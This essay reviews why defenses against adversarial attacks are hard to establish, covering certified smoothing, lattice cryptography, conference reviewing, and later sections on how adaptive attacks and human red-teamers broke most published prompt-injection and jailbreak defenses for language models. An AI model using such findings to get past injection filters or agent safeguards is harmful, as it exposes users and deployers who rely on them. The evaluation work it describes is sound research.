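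Herley was concerned that, in practice, security measures pile up, because new attacks give people reasons to add them but no observation gives a reason to drop one. For example, a different random password for every account is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from affecting the others. Someone with 100 accounts who treated this as necessary would have to memorize 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of π. In the 2017 IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley added that it had taken decades to discover that much of the standard password advice was wrong.

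A precise threat model removes part of the problem. Herley considers replacing "will avoid bad outcomes" with a list of stated goals. People can check whether a system meets stated goals, so claims about what is necessary to meet them become refutable. Suppose someone claims that only adversarial training can produce robust accuracy above 30% on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit. One network trained another way, with a proven robust accuracy of 35%, would refute that. But the stated goals may not match the harm people care about. A proof about small pixel changes won't protect a car from an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign, because the sticker isn't restricted to the 8/255 limit.

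Proofs also depend on assumptions about the attacker. As Herley notes, a successful attack will show that defenders underestimated what an attacker can do, but nothing will ever show that they overestimated it. Much research on adversarial examples assumes that the attacker has the model's weights. If no real attacker ever obtained them, defenses built on this assumption might be stronger than necessary, but no observation would prove it.

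### A proof that covers every allowed change

Certified defenses are the clearest exception to the idea that defenders can never establish their claim. For randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image, Cohen and colleagues proved exactly how much protection the vote gives. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each number in the image, p_A the probability that a noisy copy receives the most frequent label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change smaller than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

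R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of a change is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the image, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

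The proof works by finding the worst case. When an attacker shifts an image, the whole cloud of noisy copies around it shifts by the same amount. Cohen and colleagues considered every underlying classifier that gives the top label to 99% of the original cloud and found the one that would do worst on the shifted cloud. That classifier puts all of its errors beyond a flat boundary directly in the path of the shift. With these numbers, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the original image, a distance of about 1.16. Until the attacker has moved the image that far, more than half of the cloud is still on the correct side.

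No classifier with the same probabilities can do worse than this, so the proof doesn't depend on how the network works inside. It therefore doesn't need the theory whose absence worried Goodfellow and Papernot. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the probabilities alone. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives the best certificate when researchers also measure how steeply the top probability changes around the image.

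Random sampling was no help against a searching attacker, but it is useful here because the theorem turns a question about every possible attack into one about a random failure rate. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by running the network on random noisy copies of the input. If 1,000 copies all receive the same label, then by the earlier calculation p_A is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, which certifies a radius of about 1.37 at σ = 0.5. But doubling the radius at the same noise level would take more than 150 million copies, all with the same label.

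The guarantee leaves out a good deal:

- It covers only small changes. A change of size 1.16 can alter 1,000 of an image's numbers by about nine brightness steps each. But altering all 150,000 or so numbers in a 224-pixel color photograph by a single step gives a change of size 1.52, which is outside the guarantee. So it would not cover a change about as slight as the one that turned the panda into a gibbon.
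- It covers one measure of size. A slight rotation can be a very large change by this measure, even though a person would hardly notice it.
- It guarantees that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. If the classifier calls the original panda a gibbon, the certificate protects the error.
- It applies to the smoothed classifier, and not to the underlying network when someone runs it without noise.

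Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With σ = 0.5, the classifier labeled about 57% of unaltered images correctly, and for about 37% of images its label was provably correct under every change smaller than 1.0. The 37% is modest protection, but it is a true lower bound. The other 63% includes images the classifier gets wrong and images for which the proof gives no answer.

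Proofs about other kinds of software have similar limits. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, gives the example of seL4, a small operating system core with 8,700 lines of code. Researchers wrote 200,000 lines of proof to show, among other things, that it keeps data confidential. Four years later, other researchers discovered Spectre, an attack that works out secrets from small differences in processor timing. The proof contained no error, but it did not cover timing. As Böhme puts it, a proof shows that particular properties hold in a particular model under particular assumptions.

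### Cryptography and the fall of HAWK

Goodfellow and Papernot mention cryptography as a field where the defender seems to have the advantage. Under reasonable assumptions, people can send messages that an attacker can't decrypt. If cryptographers regularly establish universal claims like this one, the difficulty in machine learning may come more from neural networks than from the logic of proving a universal claim.

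Cryptographers usually argue that a scheme is secure by proving that anyone who could break it could also solve a certain mathematical problem. They generally can't prove that the problem is hard, but they believe it is because many capable people have tried to solve it and failed. The claim that no practical attack exists therefore rests partly on a proof and partly on failed attempts to solve the problem, which are much like the failed attacks that support an empirical defense.

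HAWK, a method for digital signatures designed to withstand quantum computers, shows how the second part can fail. Digital signatures confirm who sent a message. HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. The secret key is a tidy description of a lattice, and the public key is a scrambled description of the same lattice. HAWK's designers believed it would be extremely hard to recover a tidy description from the scrambled one.

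In May 2026, HAWK became one of nine candidates in the third round of a US government competition for new signature standards, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). Experts had reviewed it in two rounds over two years, but NIST still wrote in its report that a main challenge for HAWK would be to understand its "relatively novel security assumptions", as quoted in NIST's forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

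On July 28 the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in lattice cryptography. The model found a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Other researchers had already shown that such a symmetry would make HAWK easier to break, but not whether an attacker could find one.

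Straznickas and Weis (2026) estimate in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that the attack reduces the number of basic operations needed to recover a key from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512, and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. In a few hours on one server, they also recovered a complete key for HAWK-256, a weaker version that the designers had provided as a target. The HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day. According to The Hacker News (2026), the team thinks doubling the parameters would fix the problem but make HAWK uncompetitive.

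The attack refuted the claim about how strong the full-strength versions were, though they still can't be broken in practice, since 2¹⁰⁸ operations are far too many. The security proof also survived. *Summary of the HAWK attack*, an explanation that Claude wrote and the cryptographer Matthew Green posted, points out that the proof only showed that forging signatures was at least as hard as solving HAWK's lattice problem. The claim about how hard that problem was depended on earlier attacks having failed, and the new attack solved it faster than anyone had thought possible.

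Failed attacks are still evidence, though not proof, and how much they show depends on how hard people tried. HAWK's two years of review counted for less than they seemed to, because the problem was new and relatively few people had studied it. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, has been a standard since 2001. Anthropic's model improved the best attack on a version of AES-128 cut from ten rounds of scrambling to seven, but even that attack requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. Cryptographers study weakened versions partly to see how much safety margin remains. Image classifiers have no such margin at the usual limit, where the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison already gets almost a quarter of the images wrong.

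Results from late 2026 both lowered and raised confidence in lattice cryptography. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) describes a theoretical attack on some of the structured lattice problems behind two existing standards. A group of 21 cryptographers found no practical threat, and even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs. But Anthropic now has less confidence that structured lattices will remain secure in the long run. Three other papers released with the attack increased the company's confidence in unstructured lattices, and the company's search found no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system. A failed search by a very capable attacker is a good reason to trust a system more, even though the strict logic of the two claims gives failed attacks no weight.

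Unlike designers of classifiers, cryptographers can also choose the function they have to defend, and can often make a small increase in the user's work cause a huge increase in the attacker's. A classifier has to agree with people about what is in a photograph. Designers can add more noise to a smoothed classifier to certify its predictions against larger changes to an image, but it then makes more mistakes on unaltered images. When Cohen and colleagues raised the noise from 0.5 to 1.0, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 57% to 44%.

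Even in cryptography, a security proof covers only a mathematical description of a system, which can omit details that attackers exploit. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) discusses an attack on a version of SSH, a standard tool for secure remote access, that had a security proof. The proof did not account for the different ways real programs report errors. An attacker could recover some of the hidden information by sending small pieces of encrypted text and watching how the receiving program responded. Herley and van Oorschot consider "provable security" a misleading term for this reason.

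### General attack claims and modest defense claims

HAWK was also the subject of an attack paper whose universal claim had to be withdrawn. On June 25, 2026, a month before Anthropic's announcement, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described an algorithm that would recover the secret key in polynomial time. The claim was universal because it covered keys of every size: the running time would grow no faster than some fixed power of the key size. The claim depended on four unproven assumptions from number theory, which Nelson and colleagues thought very plausible but had not yet tested. They did not claim that HAWK was broken.

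Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, describes using AI models to help test the algorithm on tiny versions of HAWK. At size 8, a key step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts. At size 16, it failed in all 51. Those 51 failures are weak evidence, because even at the size-8 success rate, 51 attempts would usually all fail. Stronger evidence came from a quantity closely tied to the number of attempts needed, which grew about 360-fold when the size doubled. If the algorithm worked as claimed, the number of attempts should have grown only about eightfold. On June 30, Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that one assumption was insufficient and that the algorithm did not appear to run in polynomial time.

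Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, attacked the same scheme but only needed to show that a counterexample exists. HAWK's specification claimed certain extra protections, including some against attackers who register public keys of their own design. Dao refuted this by exhibiting weak keys. Anyone can check these keys, and later work can't change the fact that they exist. Nelson and colleagues also wrote an attack paper, but their claim depended on what happens in every case.

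General claims are also common in research on machine learning attacks. "This altered image fools this network" is existential, but "this attack works on all models" is universal, and a single resistant model refutes it. An attack can also refute somebody else's universal belief. Herley and van Oorschot give the example of return-oriented programming. Security engineers had commonly assumed that stopping attackers from inserting malicious code into a program would also stop malicious behavior. One working attack that strung together pieces of the program's own code was enough to refute this assumption. Showing that the technique threatens most software would take much more evidence.

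Defense papers, for their part, can make claims that are as easy to verify as an ordinary attack:

| Claim | Kind of paper | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This altered image fools this network | Attack | Only an error in the original test |
| This attack fools every image classifier | Attack | One classifier that resists it |
| No change within 8/255 fools this network on these images | Defense | One altered image that does |
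| Adversarial training cut errors under the fast gradient sign method from 89.4% to 17.9% | Defense | Only an error in the original test |

The last row is the result Goodfellow and colleagues reported for handwritten digits. It remains true when stronger attacks are found, but it becomes much less useful for judging whether the network is safe.

A defense paper might claim only that its method makes attacks harder. If this means that a particular attack now takes ten times as many steps, researchers can measure it. If it means that the easiest possible attack has become harder, it is a claim about every attack, including those nobody has invented. One easy new method would refute it, as with the classifier that hides its probabilities.

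Herley shows that a claim of improvement can also be too vague to test. If systems with and without a security measure suffer the same number of break-ins, its supporters can always say that attackers haven't yet tried the route it blocks. Herley proposes that supporters state in advance the conditions under which equal results would prove them wrong. For a classifier, they would name the attack, the data and the limit on changes to the input.

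The asymmetry between showing one success and ruling out every possible failure depends on what a paper claims, not on whether it presents an attack or a defense. It affects defense papers more because people usually want a defense to protect them from attacks they haven't seen, and only a universal claim covers those attacks. Authors can make a narrower claim that is harder to refute, but then they have to persuade reviewers that it is worth publishing.

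## What reviewers ask of an attack and of a defense

Reviewers seem to expect more of a defense than of an attack, but they often don't check whether a defense meets that higher standard. Leading conferences have accepted many defenses that other researchers later broke with simple methods. So the higher standard doesn't necessarily make defense papers harder to publish.

### Rev. B

Sethumadhavan and Tang published a post in favor of attack papers on October 11, 2017. In a follow-up on Computer Architecture Today, the blog run by the professional group SIGARCH, Sethumadhavan discussed how reviewers judge defenses and invented a reviewer called Rev. B to exaggerate the reviewers' faults.

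Rev. B thinks a defense is useless unless it stops the strongest attackers. Sethumadhavan replies that attackers vary widely in money, skill and patience, and that people usually build houses to keep out petty thieves, not to survive a nuclear attack. Older, simpler attacks also stay in use after better ones appear, because advanced attacks take a lot of engineering and can be fragile. Sethumadhavan makes an exception for advanced attacks that can be automated and work on a large class of systems, since these can make earlier defenses worthless.

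That exception may cover much of the research on image classifiers. Once an expert has written a program that breaks a defense, anyone can run it on thousands of images. But the expert often has to start again with the next defense. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses they studied.

Rev. B also thinks a system is either secure or not, so a defense with any weakness isn't worth publishing. Sethumadhavan answers that no system is secure and that most defense papers aim only to make attacks harder. Reviewers compare a method for saving energy with the best existing method, not with the theoretical limit, and they could do the same for security. The analogy is good, but energy use is much easier to measure. A defense that seems to beat the best existing one may just have been tested against weaker attacks.

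Rev. B sees little value in heuristic defenses, which come without a proof, because someone will break them before the next conference. Sethumadhavan replies that several broken defenses may still defeat an attacker when combined. This is possible, but it needs testing. Many of the thirteen papers claimed that their method worked even better with adversarial training, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

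The remaining views concern known attacks, proofs and false alarms:

- Rev. B wants every defense to respond to a known attack. Sethumadhavan agrees that a defense against an imagined attack may cost more than it needs to, but designers of chips take years to build a prototype and can't always wait for the attack to appear.
- Rev. B wants formal proofs. Sethumadhavan replies that proofs about real systems need many assumptions that may be false, though writing them can expose hidden problems.
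- Rev. B rejects any defense that sometimes raises a false alarm. Sethumadhavan points out that banks' fraud detection and email spam filters do so and are still useful.

Sethumadhavan, who had served on nearly twenty program committees in architecture and security, said that nobody held all of these views, though a few reviewers came close at times. That is one person's impression of reviewing in computer systems generally, but *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) described a similar attitude at machine learning conferences. As far as Carlini could tell, defense papers were accepted only if they claimed to work in all threat models, preferably with very high accuracy, and good papers on defenses for more restricted threat models were never accepted.

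### What a good test of a defense involves

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published advice for authors and reviewers that is demanding in a different way, because it concerns the quality of the evidence. They say that researchers who have spent months building a defense should then try as hard as they can to break it.

Their list of the most serious flaws has nine entries, the first of which is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. The others tell authors to:

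- state a precise threat model, in which the attacker knows how the defense works;
- attack the complete defense with attacks designed for it;
- release the code and the trained model;
- report accuracy when there is no attack;
- run basic sanity tests on the attacks;
- plot how often attacks succeed as the allowed change grows;
- check, image by image, that the adaptive attacks do better than any others;
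- describe every attack and its settings.

A defense may rely on a secret, as encryption relies on a key. But the secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker shouldn't be able to work it out by querying the system.

The sanity tests are meant to catch faulty attacks. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step, and an attacker who can see the weights should do at least as well as one who can't. Allowing larger changes should never make attacks less successful, and very large changes should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. If any of these tests fails, something is probably wrong with the attack, and its failure to break the defense is very weak evidence that the defense works.

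Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defense could pass every item on their list, and that some of the strongest defenses known in 2019 failed some. They don't require a proof or protection against every kind of attacker. A paper about a defense that stops only very small changes could follow all of their advice, as long as its authors claimed no more than that, but Rev. B would still reject it.

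### What an attack has to show

Zhang argues that people judge attacks and defenses by different standards. An attack counts as a success if it works against one model in a setting that suits the attacker. A defense has to work across many models, datasets and attackers while keeping the system accurate and fast. It may also have to avoid weakening other protections, since some methods that make a model more robust also make it leak more about its training data.

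One of Zhang's examples is gradient inversion, which recovers training data from the updates shared in federated learning. These attacks are often strongest when each update comes from a single training example, because much of the difficulty is in separating examples that participants processed together. A defense also has to work in more realistic settings.

Some of this difference is fair, because a claim about models in general needs more evidence than a claim about one model. Reviewers would be unfair if they let attack authors generalize from one model to a serious real-world threat but didn't let defense authors generalize in the same way.

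Zhang's sources suggest that attack authors sometimes get away with this. Suya and colleagues found attack papers with hand-picked threat models. Meeus and colleagues found that many papers on membership inference against language models claimed strong results despite weak controls. Du and colleagues showed that some gradient inversion threats were weaker than earlier papers had suggested. These published flaws show that reviewers can be lax about attacks. They would show a double standard only if reviewers were stricter about defenses, and Zhang didn't compare the reviews of attack and defense papers.

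Reviewers reject attack papers too. *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, a blog post by a member of the IEEE S&P program committee, describes 20 submissions, of which the conference accepted two. Many of the 20 reported real, previously unknown vulnerabilities, but the conference still rejected most of those. These papers lacked a clear threat model, a precise research question or a method that others could scrutinize, and read more like technical reports than scientific papers. One of the two accepted papers had some of the same faults, but the committee took it because its vulnerabilities were so serious.

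Two out of 20 is about what to expect at a conference that accepts one submission in eight, and the post covers security in general, not only attacks on machine learning models. Still, the post contradicts the simplest version of the premise about reviewers, that an attack paper only needs to demonstrate a failure.

Even Tramèr and colleagues' paper, which broke thirteen published defenses, had a mixed reception at NeurIPS. The meta-review records concerns about how they chose the defenses and analyzed the results. The reviewers recommended acceptance after several rounds of discussion, agreeing that the paper had value "although being not perfect". One reviewer urged the team to be much more rigorous about what their attackers could know and do.

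Some of Carlini and colleagues' 2019 advice is for attackers. Researchers who invent a new attack should first try it on defenses already known to be broken, and should release their code. They also have to stay within the limits in the defense's threat model, since exceeding them by mistake can produce a false report of a break. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* describes an attack whose code allowed changes of up to 160/255, 20 times the limit of 8/255. A change of 128/255 is enough to turn any photograph into a plain gray square. When the attack stayed within the limit, the defense kept some of its robustness.

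### Defenses that passed review

If reviewers had consistently applied the 2019 advice, few easily broken defenses would have reached the leading conferences after that year. Standards did improve, since according to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defense papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet all thirteen defenses they tested failed.

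The team's attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Most of the defenses added no robustness, because the team could push accuracy down to that of an ordinary undefended model. They shared the results with the defenses' authors, and all but one group, which didn't reply, agreed that the attacks worked. The team reported on every defense they had chosen, so they didn't hide any that survived. They didn't conclude that the underlying ideas were worthless. Some version might work, but somebody would have to show it with stronger tests.

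Carlini was more worried by how the defenses failed than by how many failed. Most of them made it hard for an attacker to compute a useful gradient, the same flaw that had undermined the ICLR 2018 defenses. Several papers had argued at length that this was not why their methods worked.

Carlini blamed three things. Testing a defense is hard, especially for people trained in machine learning rather than security. There were too few qualified reviewers for the 50 to 100 defenses submitted to each recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Authors also had little reason to test thoroughly, because breaking their own defense after six months of work would leave them with nothing to publish.

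The shortage of reviewers matters even if most of them are competent. Suppose a conference receives 75 defenses and assigns three reviewers to each at random. If half of the reviewers know how to test a defense, about nine papers will have no qualified reviewer.

IEEE S&P 2024 accepted a defense called Sabre. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that fixing one line of the evaluation code, which had used an approximate gradient instead of the real one, reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. According to *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024), Sabre's authors replied that their first code release was incomplete and added a component that the paper hadn't described. A second one-line change broke that version. They produced another revision in late May, and a third one-line change broke that too.

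Carlini argued that reviewers could have spotted the problem without running any code. The paper reported more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change every pixel by half the brightness range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every digit into the same gray square, so no classifier can get more than about 10% right. The 2019 advice had given this exact example.

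The paper also reported 94% accuracy under attack and 83% without one. A good attack can't raise accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. Sabre's explanation was that the method removed noise from the input. Carlini replied that, if so, doing nothing would have been a stronger attack than the ones the paper used.

IEEE S&P had accepted another paper with an impossible result the year before. The paper reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by 2.5 times the full brightness range, although a change of 1.0 times the range is enough to replace an image with any other.

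By then Carlini had broken more than 30 published defenses. These cases show that reviewers at a leading security conference, where people might expect the strictest review of defenses, sometimes missed errors that a simple check would have caught. They can't be used to estimate an acceptance rate, and Carlini looked for papers that seemed wrong.

### Twelve defenses for language models

Researchers who defend language models, mostly against jailbreaks and prompt injections, have run into the same problem. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), later published at USENIX Security, tested twelve defenses.

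Some of the defenses add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some use a separate filter to flag suspicious text, and some run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. For each defense, the team chose the attack that seemed most likely to work from three automated methods and a human competition. The competition had more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The team didn't try to limit how much computing the attacks used, because they only wanted to know whether each defense could be broken.

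The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The defense MetaSecAlign had a reported failure rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for AI agents, and the new attack raised it to 96%.

The next table shows some AgentDojo results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack is an automated search with up to 800 tries.

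| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard and MELON look perfect against the fixed attack. PIGuard also gives the most protection against the adaptive attack, but with it the model completes only about half as many ordinary tasks.

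The fixed attack is even less informative on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. It never succeeded there, even with no defense, while the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time. A researcher who tested a useless defense with only the fixed attack would have recorded a perfect score.

People were better attackers than the automated search. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The comparison favors the humans because hundreds of them could try each scenario, but the best individual who attempted all 29 also beat the search, succeeding on 75%.

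These results are strong evidence that many defenses fail against a determined attacker, but they don't show that every known approach fails. The team left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems can do fewer kinds of tasks, though.

It is also only partly a test of reviewers, because some of the twelve defenses did not come from research papers. Model Armor is a commercial product from Google, and Prompt Sandwiching comes from an online tutorial. Conferences had published at least four of the others: Circuit Breakers at NeurIPS, MELON at ICML, Data Sentinel at IEEE S&P and PIGuard at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

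Other researchers have found similar gaps. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recounts a study by Zhan and colleagues, who tested eight published defenses and beat each one more than half of the time with adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defenses that rarely failed on a fixed benchmark failed up to 50% of the time under adaptive attack.

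A narrower defense did better in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), where attackers tried to extract secrets that a model had been told to protect. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks. That doesn't prove the check would stop every attack, but it is much easier to work out what such a check can stop than to predict how a language model will behave.

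The largest open question is whether defenses that control an agent's actions, instead of trying to recognize malicious text, can withstand attackers who know the rules those defenses enforce. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test for this, but the answer was still unknown in June 2026. The field is confident in these defenses, but if they fail as earlier ones did, researchers are "repeating" an old mistake.

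### Getting accepted and staying unbroken

A few reviewers decide within months whether to accept a defense. Whether it survives after that depends on how good it is and whether anyone seriously tries to break it. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted only one paper that re-tested earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. Some re-tests cover a dozen defenses at once, but many published defenses have probably never faced a serious independent attack. In 2024 Carlini thought hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, were capable of breaking such defenses, and was surprised that dozens weren't racing to do so. Carlini offered to buy dinner for the first person to break the next such defense at a top security conference.

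A defense that nobody has broken may be strong, or it may be untested by serious attacks. The large number of broken defenses is also hard to interpret, because reviewers may favor the papers that are most likely to be wrong. If only very strong claims impress reviewers, and weak tests make a defense look strong, authors who test carefully are at a disadvantage.

Suppose researchers submit 40 defenses to a conference. Twenty have careful tests and modest results, and the other 20 have weak tests and impressive results that are wrong. If reviewers accept 10% of the first group and 40% of the second, the conference publishes two sound defenses and eight unsound ones. Four-fifths of the published defenses can then be broken, compared with half of those submitted. These numbers are invented, but Carlini described the same pattern in 2020, with reviewers rejecting narrow, careful papers and accepting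 ambitious ones that were wrong.

This would explain how reviewers can be too strict about how much a defense must achieve and also too lenient about the evidence that it does. The overall effect could be to raise or lower the acceptance rate for defenses. Careful defenses would be harder to publish than attacks, while overstated defenses might be fairly easy to publish, which would fit with the slight majority of defense papers at the main machine learning conferences.

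Reviewers accepted many defenses that had not ruled out even fairly simple attacks. This weakens the argument that attack papers are easier to get accepted because a defense has to rule out every failure.

### The cost of each mistake

The best reason to hold defenses to a higher bar is that a false claim of safety can hurt people who rely on it. A company might connect an AI agent to its customers' email because a published filter appears to stop prompt injection. One reason Nasr and colleagues give for publishing their attacks is that, without public tests, people may deploy defenses that offer only a false sense of security. A mistaken attack paper may lead readers to waste money on a problem they don't have, but it is less likely to expose them to a new danger.

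A simple calculation shows how this affects the evidence a reviewer should want. Let p be the probability that a defense works as claimed, B the benefit of publishing it if it does, and H the harm if it doesn't. Publishing does more good than harm on average when

p · B > (1 − p) · H, or equivalently p > H / (H + B)

If accepting a defense that fails does as much harm as accepting one that works does good, a reviewer should accept any defense that is more likely than not to work. If the harm is nine times as large, the reviewer should be at least 90% sure. The same rule applies to attacks, but the required probability is usually lower because accepting a failed attack does less harm. It is also easier to reach that probability because anyone can rerun the attack. Reviewers could therefore reasonably ask for more evidence from a defense without being biased against defenses.

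The harm may be smaller than it looks, though, because other researchers can test a published defense before anyone deploys it. They can't easily test one that a conference rejected and its authors abandoned. This argument works only if people do test published defenses.

Partial protection also has value. Even Nasr and colleagues, who broke every filter they tried, think filters can usefully block unsophisticated attacks as one part of a broader defense. Their value depends on who is attacking. If a filter stops 95% of crude attacks and 5% of skilled ones, and 98 of every 100 attacks are crude, it stops about 93% of all attacks. But if each skilled attack does 1,000 times as much damage as a crude one, the filter prevents only about 9% of the damage. Sethumadhavan's point about petty thieves is a good reason to publish such a filter, but not to give an AI agent access to a bank account.

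False alarms also cost money and make a system less useful. The Protect AI filter mistook ordinary text for attacks and cut the share of completed tasks from 74% to 39%. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that if attacks are rare and do little damage, any loss of ordinary accuracy may be unacceptable. An exaggerated attack paper can lead people to accept such losses for no benefit. An engineer who reads that attackers can reconstruct training data from shared updates might add noise that makes the model worse, even if the attack works only when each update comes from a single example. Herley's work suggests that once a protection is in place, it is hard to find evidence that would justify removing it.

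These burdens are a reason to hold attack papers to a higher standard when they claim that a threat is serious in practice, but not to accept weaker evidence for defenses. A better way to help defense authors would be to accept smaller claims, as Carlini suggested in 2020. A reviewer could ask that a paper on a filter state which attackers the filter stops, how much harder it makes attacks for the rest, and what problems it causes ordinary users, and then judge whether the tests support those statements.

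Some authors already work this way. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) sets out to measure how much a fixed benchmark overstates the protection its defenses give, and whether the gap comes from the attacker's extra tries or from what the attacker learns during the attack. It also measures how much the defenses reduce performance on harmless requests, and its authors released 664 attacks that had succeeded against defended models.

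## What counts as new, and attacks carried to new domains

Reviewers also want a paper to be new. An attack paper can meet this demand by targeting something nobody has attacked before, and companies keep releasing new models. Novelty is harder to show for a defense, because reviewers can compare it with simple older methods. But the advantage belongs mainly to attacks on new targets, and some of those attacks prove much weaker than they first looked. In 2024 researchers proposed at least ten new methods for working out whether a text was in a language model's training data. When another team ran five of them on a fairer test, none did significantly better than guessing.

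### What reviewers mean by novelty

Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues (2022), in *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system*, interviewed 21 people who had served at least twice on the program committees of leading security conferences. Asked how they evaluate papers, 19 brought up novelty, far more than mentioned any other criterion. Nine mentioned correctness, seven the quality of the evaluation and three whether the work was practical.

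The 19 reviewers didn't all mean the same thing. The figure combines 17 who talked about novelty itself with others who talked about progress over earlier work or the research problem. One reviewer wanted a new insight but didn't need a paper to be the first in its area. Another judged novelty by how interesting the paper was, and a third looked for a new method, a new attack or something previously unknown. A fourth asked whether a paper had a "sufficient delta" from earlier work, and called novelty "definitely subjective". A known attack on a new kind of system would satisfy the reviewer who counts new attacks, but perhaps not the one who wants an insight.

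Reviewers were more specific about what they dislike, giving 16 criteria for judging a paper but 52 "red flags" that could get one rejected. Several of these could get a routine attack paper rejected, including "trivial advancement", a missing attack model, and tests run only under suitable conditions. One reviewer thought low acceptance rates encourage people to look for reasons to reject, and so to focus on how authors carried out the work instead of its content. This could hurt defenses more, since a defense paper usually has more experiments to criticize. But the interviews covered security research in general, and only two of the 21 reviewers listed machine learning or AI security among their interests, so the interviews can't settle whether reviewers find attacks more novel than defenses.

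### A new method, target or threat model

Zhang argues that an attack paper can establish its contribution by introducing a new kind of attack, applying a known technique to a new target, or showing that a system fails under a threat model nobody has tested. For example, the fast gradient sign method was a new way to fool image classifiers. Applying it to a system that reads X-rays would test a new target, and attacking that system without access to its weights would test a new threat model.

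Five methods, ten targets and three threat models can be combined in 150 ways, and an eleventh target adds 15 more. Most of these combinations wouldn't make good papers, but their number grows with every new model and, as Zhang adds, with every new way of connecting a model to other software.

Defense researchers could also expand their options by applying a known defense to a new target, but reviewers can ask whether a simpler method would do as well. For image classifiers, that method is adversarial training. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) still considered it the simplest way to get a measurable improvement. A clever new defense that does slightly worse than adversarial training is hard to recommend, whereas the first attack on a new kind of system has no earlier attack to beat.

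It is fair to ask for the comparison, because users need to know which defense to choose. Attack papers also have to make it once their domain is no longer new. The second team to attack the same speech recognizer has to show that its attack is quieter, is faster, or needs less access.

Attack papers that break a named defense have much less of an advantage. If a paper breaks a little-known published defense with a standard adaptive attack, the result is correct and useful to anyone about to rely on that defense, but a reviewer could reasonably say that it contains no new idea. The best-known papers of this type each tested nine or more defenses, so they could describe a pattern of failure as well as individual cases. If one more break counts as a "trivial advancement", researchers have little reason to check any single defense, which may be partly why Carlini and colleagues found so few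 re-tests in 2019.

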